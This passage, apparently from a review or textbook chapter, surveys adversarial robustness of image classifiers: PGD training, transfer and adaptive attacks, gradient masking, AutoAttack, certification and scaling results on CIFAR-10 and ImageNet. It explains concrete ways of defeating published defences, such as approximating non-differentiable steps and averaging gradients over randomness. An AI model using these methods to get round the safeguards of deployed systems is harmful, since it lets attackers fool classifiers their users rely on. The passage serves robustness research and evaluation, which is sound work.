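The 3.5% for the ordinary wide network is probably too high. Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD images on one ordinarily trained wide network and tested them on another, trained from a different random start. The second network classified 0.0% of them correctly. Those images obeyed the same per-pixel limit, so the second network's true robust accuracy can't be above 0.0%, and there is little reason to think the first network's is much better. The white-box attack that gave 3.5% therefore seems to have missed some adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues also measured 0.00% for an ordinary wide network under twenty-step PGD.

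Attackers often don't have the target's weights, but they can still mount a transfer attack by training a substitute network, making adversarial images for it and submitting them to the target. Such attacks were much less effective against the PGD-trained wide network. Seven-step images made on an ordinary wide network reduced its accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%. The attack worked better when the substitute had the same adversarial training. Images made on a separately trained copy of the robust network reduced accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the same attack with white-box access. Mądry and colleagues found that widening the network and training against stronger attacks both made transfer harder, and that the gradients of separately trained networks became less alike.

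This protection weakens quickly outside the limit used in training. Students in Mądry's group, who released the software library *robustness* in 2019, trained another residual network on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255. It scored 87.0% on unaltered images and 53.5% under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, but only 18.1% at 16/255. A change of 16/255 is only about 6% of the colour range, and a person would normally still recognise the object easily.

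Training with a larger ε helps against larger changes but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. MadryLab compared ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 was more accurate under attack at 8/255 (19.6% versus 13.1%) but less accurate on unaltered images (47.9% versus 62.4%). Under attack at 4/255, both networks were about 33% accurate.

### Why robust networks need more capacity

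A network's capacity is roughly how complicated a function it can represent, and it grows with the number of filters and weights. Mądry and colleagues tested its effect by training networks to classify handwritten digits. They started with a very small convolutional network, with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Ordinary training produced accurate classifiers even at small sizes, but with PGD training the smallest networks gave every image the same label.

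This collapse keeps the worst-case loss lower when a network is too small to be both accurate and stable. A network that ignores its input and assigns each of ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, whatever the attacker does. A network that classifies digits well but is easy to fool can be confidently wrong on attacked images, where its loss can be many times higher.

On CIFAR-10, the narrow network learned to classify but could not fit the attacked training images well. Its average loss on them at the end of training was 1.11, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% on the correct label. The wide network's loss was about fifty times lower, at 0.0218, which corresponds to about 98%. With ordinary training, both networks had a final loss of about 0.004 on the original images, so the extra width helped only in fitting the attacked ones.

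Mądry and colleagues explain this with a picture in two dimensions. A straight line separates points of two colours, and each point sits at the centre of a square, which is the shape of the per-pixel limit in two dimensions. The line can still cut through the corners of some squares, and each cut-off corner is a set of adversarial examples. To keep every square on the correct side, the boundary has to bend around the corners. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the corresponding box has 2^3,072 corners.

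No boundary could separate the squares if they overlapped. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) checked this for CIFAR-10 by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest L-infinity distance was 0.212, about 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Boxes that extend only eight steps from each of these images can't overlap, so some classifier gets every version of every training image right. The difficulty is finding it with a network of practical size and classifying new images equally well.

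Later theory supports the link between robustness and network size. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) studied how many parameters a ReLU network needs to correctly label every point within a chosen distance of each training example. The number depends on the ratio of that distance to the largest one possible, which is half the gap between the closest examples with different labels. When the ratio is tiny, robust fitting needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors, but the number required increases as the ratio grows.

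Kim and colleagues' main results use straight-line distance, but they also prove a result for the L-infinity limit. If the ratio is above one half, some datasets with more images than values per image require a first layer with at least as many units as each image has values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the ratio is about 0.3 (0.031 divided by half of 0.212), so this requirement does not apply. The proofs also concern worst-case datasets rather than photographs. They show that robustness can require a larger network, but they don't establish how much larger a CIFAR-10 network has to be.

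### Training loss and the guarantee

The wide network misclassified 54.2% of the test images under twenty-step PGD, including those it already got wrong without the attack. Its final loss was only 0.0218. If that were the true value of ρ, at most about 3% of images could have an adversarial example within the limit.

Most of this discrepancy comes from the difference between training images and new ones. The wide network classified every training image correctly even under the PGD attack it had trained against. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) found the same pattern in a similar network, which fitted the whole training set under attack but scored only 47% on attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over. Widening the 2017 network cut its adversarial training loss by a factor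 of fifty but raised its accuracy on attacked test images only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The average worst-case loss, ρ, is therefore not small on new images. Every image that the network gets wrong under attack has a loss of at least 0.69, so an error rate of 54.2% means that ρ is at least 0.37. The guarantee is useful for at most 46% of images, and even for those it depends on PGD having found the worst version of each.

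PGD can't establish that it has found the maximum loss within the per-pixel limit. The true maximum is at least as high as the loss PGD reaches, so the measured value of ρ is a lower bound, on the training images as well as the new ones. Stronger attacks reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) notes that calculating the distance at which a ReLU network's answer first changes is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

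Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to look for such attacks in a public contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017). They released their training code and the design of a second network trained the same way, but kept its weights secret. The best transfer attack on the leaderboard reduced the network's accuracy to 63.4%. They published the weights in December 2017, when twenty-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.0%. By the following August, PGD with ten random restarts had reduced it to 45.2%, and a new gradient-based attack to 44.7%. The drop of 2.3 points in eight months suggests that PGD had been close to the strongest attack available at the time, at least for a network trained this way.

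## Networks that looked robust until a better attack was tried

Mądry and colleagues also trained a version of their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images instead of PGD images. It classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD with the same per-pixel limit, so testing it only with FGSM would have made it look almost fully robust.

The network had learned to handle FGSM images specifically. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a single altered version of each image, so the added pattern can reveal the label, which researchers call label leaking. This happens when ε is large. When ε is small, the loss is close to linear inside the ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD.

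A test with a weak attack can therefore greatly overestimate robustness. In an extreme case mentioned by Mądry and colleagues, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7, on the scale from 0 to 1, after testing only with FGSM. But an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and then no classifier can do better than guessing.

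### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, although these still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design causes the masking, and found three forms of it and a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the computation has no useful slope. A defence called thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly larger value gives the same row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the forward pass normally, but on the backward pass replaces the encoding, which rises in steps, with a ramp of about the same shape. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. Other defences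 clean up the image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression. The cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so the attacker can skip the cleaning step on the backward pass.

Defences that add randomness, such as resizing the image by a random amount, produce stochastic gradients. A step based on one random draw may not work on the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over several draws. Against a defence that randomly switches off units in the network, ten draws per step were enough.

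Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before it classifies the image. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive steps, and 200 slopes of 0.9 have a product of less than a billionth. Athalye and colleagues avoid backpropagating through this computation by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged, or by approximating it on the backward pass.

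Masking can also occur because a network is too confident. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 does not change the label it gives any image, but it turns a lead of 1 point into a lead of 1,000. The computer then stores the probability of the top label as exactly 1 and all the others as 0, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero and PGD does not move. Croce and Hein found almost this situation in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which was 81.3% accurate on unaltered images. An attack using cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, while one using a different loss lowered it to 41.2%.

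### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, always within the threat model that the defence's own paper had set. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers had not intended as a defence. For several of the defences, the accuracy before and after was as follows:

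| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Cleaning the image, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

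All but the last of these used a per-pixel limit of about 8/255. The designers of random resizing had considered an attack over many random draws and dismissed it as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over draws was enough to defeat the defense. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which resembles PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, and their attack fooled it on 45% of images.

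The two defences that survived both used adversarial training. The 2017 method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other, which trained the network partly on adversarial images made for an earlier network, kept about 15% under a limit half as large, where the 2017 method keeps more than 70%. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no extra robustness. Adding thermometer encoding reduced robustness, because its designers had trained the network against a weak attack and it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

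Some of the original results already suggested that the attacks were too weak. The network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training scored 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made for a different network. An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, so the white-box attack must have been failing. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs. The others are that a one-step attack beats an iterative one, that random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients find none, that an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images, and that raising ε does not make the attack succeed more often. The Llama 3.2 Vision model described earlier showed this last sign when it did better at 128/255 than at 4/255.

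Researchers then began to treat the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they argue that the five signs do not cover every case of masking, a point Athalye and colleagues had already made. The signs can expose a bad evaluation, but a defence that shows none of them may still be weak.

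### Adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks defeated these defences. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is finished, with full knowledge of how it works, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders then change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and a new one is needed. Athalye and colleagues compare this to keeping test data separate from training data.

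They also reject any artificial limit on the attacker's computing time, because a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. They recommend running several attacks on each image and counting the image as robust only if all of them fail, since different attacks often succeed on different images.

Adaptive attacks depend on the skill and effort of whoever designs them, usually the person who designed the defence and would prefer the attack to fail. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines had overestimated their networks' robustness, and they wanted a test that left the evaluator nothing to adjust.

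### AutoAttack

Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each network with the same settings every time:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same version of PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine wrong labels.
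4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

The automatic step size addresses PGD's tendency to overshoot. It starts at 2ε, enough to move a colour value across its whole permitted interval. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path.

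In the earlier worked example, the loss eventually rose on only every second step, so this rule would keep halving the step size and bring the attack closer to the ridge.

The new loss deals with overconfident networks. For an image that the network classifies correctly, it is

loss = −(highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 10, 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it, so inflating a network's scores can't hide its gradients. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label.

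Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than changing the step size did. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for the per-pixel limit. The best fixed-step attack using cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Setting the step size automatically lowered this to 54.00%, and also replacing cross-entropy with the new loss lowered it to 48.53%.

Some of the four attacks succeed where others fail. One CIFAR-10 network, by Pang and colleagues, had an accuracy of 89.48% under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Another, by Xiao and colleagues, had an accuracy of 79.28% under FAB, the same as on unaltered images. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered that network's accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

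Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The worst case among those trained on CIFAR-10 was a network by Wang and Zhang, which fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%.

The 2017 adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The best attack in the public contest had already reduced it to 44.7%. Several newer defences that had reported much higher figures now ranked below this network. A three-point drop after three years of stronger attacks is good evidence that its robustness under the per-pixel limit is mostly real. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

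### RobustBench and the search for smaller changes

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only networks that have generally nonzero gradients with respect to the image, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These three conditions correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradients. A fixed set of attacks is a poor way to measure defences that break them, though such defences may still be robust. If an adaptive attack reduces a listed network's accuracy further, RobustBench can use the lower figure.

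AutoAttack could still be missing adversarial examples in the networks that qualify. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested this with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the network instead of staying within a fixed limit, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every ε. They chose the best combinations of attacks using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

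Under the usual per-pixel limits, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 networks. It was slightly weaker on average, leaving robust accuracy 0.2 points higher, even though it was allowed 12,000 passes through the network per image and AutoAttack needed at most 6,691. When the limit applied instead to the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks. Robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average, and one ImageNet network fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.

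AutoAttack's scores for the per-pixel limit therefore seem close to the best that current gradient-based attacks can do. The new combinations include a modified version of AutoAttack's PGD, so the agreement is only partly independent. They also contain only gradient-based attacks, so they cannot fairly test a network that masks its gradients.

Scionis and colleagues object more strongly to ranking networks at a single per-pixel limit, ε. When they varied ε, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ranking. They propose ranking networks by the whole curve of accuracy against ε. This seems a better summary when nobody knows how large the attacker's changes will be, although they found only one pair that swapped places above the usual limit.

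### One-step training and its sudden collapse

One-step training can still work. In *Fast is better than free*, the source of the six-minute training described earlier, Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point in the ball. Under AutoAttack, their CIFAR-10 network scored 43.21%, less than a percentage point below the 2017 network.

Adversarial training with FGSM can go well for many passes through the data before it suddenly fails. Within a few updates, the network's accuracy under PGD falls from its peak to almost zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it becomes more likely as ε grows.

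Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for where in the network the collapse begins. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks and an ε of 16/255. Before, during and after the collapse, they added small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive to these changes than the late ones. When the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, and they ended up far more distorted than the late ones.

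Lin and colleagues computed the singular values of each layer's weights, which measure how much the layer can amplify different patterns in its input. After the collapse, the largest values in the early layers had nearly tripled. The researchers concluded that a few large weights had formed a shortcut that allows the network to recognise one-step perturbations without learning to resist other changes within the limit.

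They tested this by deleting weights from a network that had already collapsed and had 26% accuracy under FGSM. Deleting the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers lowered that accuracy by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Deleting small weights from the same layers made almost no difference, and deleting large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect than deleting them from the early layers.

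This is fairly good evidence that the trick against FGSM depends on large weights in the early layers. The evidence that the trick was suppressing real robustness is weaker, because 2.65% is very little and removing the trick did not restore most of the network's robustness. The study also concerns a failure of one-step training, and a network trained on PGD images may not use its early layers in the same way.

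Lin and colleagues' remedy, called LAP, disturbs the weights during training so that no shortcut can settle. It changes them in the direction that raises the loss, most strongly in the first layer. By the fifth layer, the setting that controls the size of the disturbance has fallen to about a sixth of its first-layer value, and in the last layers it is close to zero. One backward pass supplies the gradients for both the image and the weights, so the extra cost is small. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained and tested at the same ε:

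| Training on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start within ε | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
| The same with LAP | 43.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 11.8 |
| One step, random start within 2ε | 44.2% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
| The same with LAP | 45.0% | 19.6% | 8.9% | 11.8 |
| Two-step PGD | 42.9% | 17.9% | 3.8% | 16.4 |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.4% | 22.0% | 10.9% | 59.1 |

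LAP prevented the collapse in every case. But at 16/255, doubling the range of the random start also prevented it, and LAP then added only about a point. LAP's advantage was clearest at 32/255, where both one-step methods collapsed without it. Ten-step PGD remained the most robust at every ε, but took about five times as much computation.

Disturbing only the first layer did not prevent the collapse, and disturbing all layers equally lowered clean accuracy considerably. The shortcut therefore seems to involve several early layers, and disturbing the late layers hurts more than it helps.

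### Proofs of robustness

Every figure so far depends on the attack that produced it. A certificate avoids this dependence because it is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the label a network gives to a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

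When the two bounds are close together, they determine the robust accuracy almost exactly. Croce and Hein tested a network for handwritten digits that Zhang and colleagues had trained so that its robustness could be proved. At an ε of 0.3, the proof guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack showed it was at most 93.96%. The original paper had reported 96.38% under an attack, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

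A certificate guarantees that the label is stable inside the ball, but the label may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a network can have a certificate for an image it confidently mislabels. The certificate also does not cover changes outside the ball, however harmless they look to a person.

Several methods can guarantee that no permitted change to an image will alter its label. Verification treats the network and the permitted changes as a system of constraints and looks for a solution in which the label changes. Solving this exactly takes too long for large networks, so most verifiers solve an easier problem, which sometimes gives no answer. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. It works with any network, but needs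 many runs per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

The method that Brau and colleagues favour builds the guarantee into the network. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if its list of scores never moves more than L times as far as the image does. If L is known, the lead of the top score over the next one shows how far the image must move before the label can change:

certified distance = lead ÷ (L × √2)

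Both distances here are straight-line distances. In one of Brau and colleagues' examples, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but changed its label when the image was moved by about 0.07. A network with an L of 1 had a lead of 0.34 on the same image, which gives a certified distance of 0.24. Computing that distance takes a single forward pass.

That distance is small compared with the per-pixel limit. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of 1.74. A certified distance of 0.24 guarantees the label only for changes of about 1.1/255 in every value. Certificates designed for the per-pixel limit avoid this loss, but the accuracy they guaranteed was lower than the best accuracy measured under attack. In 2021, the network built from L-inf-dist neurons, mentioned earlier, had certificates at 8/255 for 35.42% of CIFAR-10 test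 images. The best network in Croce and Hein's comparison a year before had scored 59.53% under AutoAttack at the same limit.

Requiring the scores to change slowly makes it harder to separate images that look alike. Brau and colleagues report that training for larger certified distances lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They describe the gap between certified and measured robustness as narrowing, partly because researchers now also train on artificially generated images, which have added up to 8 points of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points. The method is less suited to transformers, the design behind most large language models. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and no transformer has certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

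A certificate can also be wrong because the program implements the proof incorrectly. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues checked a published certifier with formal methods and found errors that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of test digits at a straight-line distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way of estimating L can also cause errors because it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certified distance that is too large.

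## How far robust accuracy has risen, and where people fail too

Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to almost 74%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached the higher figure by training a network on about 300 million computer-generated images, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The network still misclassified about a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack, whereas the best ordinary networks classify 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

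RobustBench lists the networks that mark the main steps:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Early stopping, no extra images | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
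| 2023 | 50 million generated images of higher quality | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks also differ in size and training details, so the gaps between rows do not measure the effect of each change exactly.

### The TRADES loss and early stopping

A network can fail under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify that image correctly but change its answer somewhere in the ball. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues designed the TRADES loss in 2019 to penalise the two failures separately:

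loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β × max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the unaltered image, and the maximum is over all images x′ in the ball. The KL divergence measures how far one list of probabilities, p, is from another, q. It is the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) over all labels, and it is zero when the two lists are identical.

Suppose there are two labels, and the network assigns the correct one a probability of 90% on the unaltered image and 60% on the worst altered version. The first term is 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the loss is 0.105 + 5 × 0.226, or about 1.24. If no permitted change could move the probabilities, the loss would be 0.105. The 2017 method computes the loss only on the attacked image, so it has no setting that weighs error on the unaltered image against changes in the prediction under attack.

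Raising β normally increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, but the best setting depends on the network. The 2023 network in the table did best with β = 5. Wu, Song and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 94.4% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy, from 71.3% to 70.7%.

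The table may overstate how much TRADES itself contributed. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020 that adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting. After a certain point in training, accuracy on attacked test images falls even as the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays steady. The remedy is early stopping, which means attacking a held-out set of training images after each pass through the data and keeping the version of the network that does best on them. Rice and colleagues used the 2017 loss with early stopping and scored 53.4%, slightly above the TRADES network, although their network was wider. They argued that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains reported for newer training methods.

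### Extra and generated images

Training on more images addresses the cause of overfitting, while early stopping only limits the damage. The 2020 project that scored 65.9% in the table also trained a network of the same design without the extra images, which scored 57.2%. The extra images raised the score by almost nine points, more than the difference between most training methods.

Suitable real photographs are scarce, so researchers turned to images made by diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. A diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set can produce millions of new images of frogs and ships. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training. With only real images, their network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under forty-step PGD. With 90% generated images, it had 94.4% and 73.8%. Using no real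 images lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Researchers have not settled why generated images help so much. The usual explanation is the images' quality, and training on images from better generators has produced more robust networks. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suspect that quality may not be the main factor, and cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

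### The scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation would solve the problem. They trained residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

loss = A ÷ N^p + B ÷ D^q + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Both B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, measured by a score called FID, which is zero for a perfect match. E was 0.56 for one of the best generators, which had an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator.

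The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so with a hundred times more computation, the network should be about nine times larger and the dataset about eleven times larger. By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their own record network was much larger and processed 500 million images in training, counting repeats.

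The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Coming close to that level would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network needed. 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this.

The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is good, because the formula accurately predicted the loss for two generators that the researchers had left out when fitting it. The plateau is less certain. Fitting a formula that contains the constant E will usually produce some value for it. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve without this constant, and it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, already below the supposed minimum of 0.56 for the same images. The estimate of 10^30 operations also extends the curve to about a billion times the computation of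 the largest training run, and assumes that nobody finds a better kind of network or training method.

### Results since 2024

Wu and colleagues have since passed the record with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. Earlier robust transformers had done worse on CIFAR-10 than convolutional networks, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With 50 million generated images, a transformer with a third as many weights as the 2023 record network reached 71.3% robust accuracy. A larger transformer trained five times as long reached 74.97%, with 95.8% clean accuracy. That is 1.3 points more robust accuracy and about two points more clean accuracy than the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The April 2026 version of RobustBench did not include this result and still ranked the 2024 network first.

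*MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues, reported a gain in robust accuracy that disappeared under an attack adapted to the method. The method modifies an adversarially trained network by replacing values close to their average with the average itself before each activation function, which removes small variations. This raised the 2024 record network's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the replacement is flat around the average, which produces shattered gradients, and an attack that approximated this step on the backward pass lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered a modified network's score from 44.78% to 42.25%.

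Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on diffusion-generated images and also trained it to imitate a diffusion model's internal activations. An extra term in the training loss pushes the classifier's representation of an attacked image, once passed through a small adapter network, to point in the same direction as the diffusion model's representation of a slightly noisy copy of the original image. The diffusion model stays fixed and is needed only during training, so the finished classifier is no slower.

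On CIFAR-10, this raised the smaller transformer's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0% and its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%. The gain was larger without generated images, where a convolutional network's robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.7% and its clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. To check whether training on noisy images was enough, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy images. Robust accuracy was 62.6% with the classifier, 64.1% with the diffusion model and 63.4% with neither, so the benefit seems to depend on learning to generate images.

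On ImageNet at 4/255, the same method raised the robust accuracy of one convolutional network from 54.3% to 56.4% and that of a transformer from 54.9% to 55.5%. Much larger training runs have done better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion weights on about a billion captioned images from the web. Under AutoAttack it reached 71.0% on 5,000 test images, 11.4 points above the previous record. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly used full-sized images and three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

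### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying how well an ordinary network would do. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the missing comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives averages for the three groups tested under a per-pixel limit:

| Dataset and limit | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar design |
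|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

Comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design is a better way to judge how much accuracy on unaltered images adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary networks also benefit from newer designs. The comparison is still rough. For about half of the 186 networks, Bunzel found no published figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used the figure for a related one. Many of the robust networks were also trained on millions of generated images that their ordinary counterparts didn't have, so for those networks the comparison probably understates the loss.

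The gap is smaller for the most robust networks. The ten best on CIFAR-10 trail the best ordinary network by an average of 5.9 points, while the ten best on ImageNet trail by 13.1. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also narrow the gap. One such system on RobustBench, which mixes the two networks' outputs, has 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

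In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that for some data no training method can avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In their example, each input is labelled +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. Thousands of other features are mostly noise, but the average value of each is shifted slightly towards the correct label. Averaging these weak features together can identify the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who moves each one the other way by a little more than that shift makes their combined average indicate the wrong label. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%. They proved that in this example any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

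In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues attribute the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the way researchers define robustness. The usual objective requires full confidence in the original label everywhere in the ball, so it penalizes a classifier that correctly becomes less certain as an image becomes less clear. Their alternative compares the network's output on each altered image with the true label probabilities for that image. A classifier that always gave the true probabilities would then be perfectly robust and as accurate as possible, so the two aims could not conflict.

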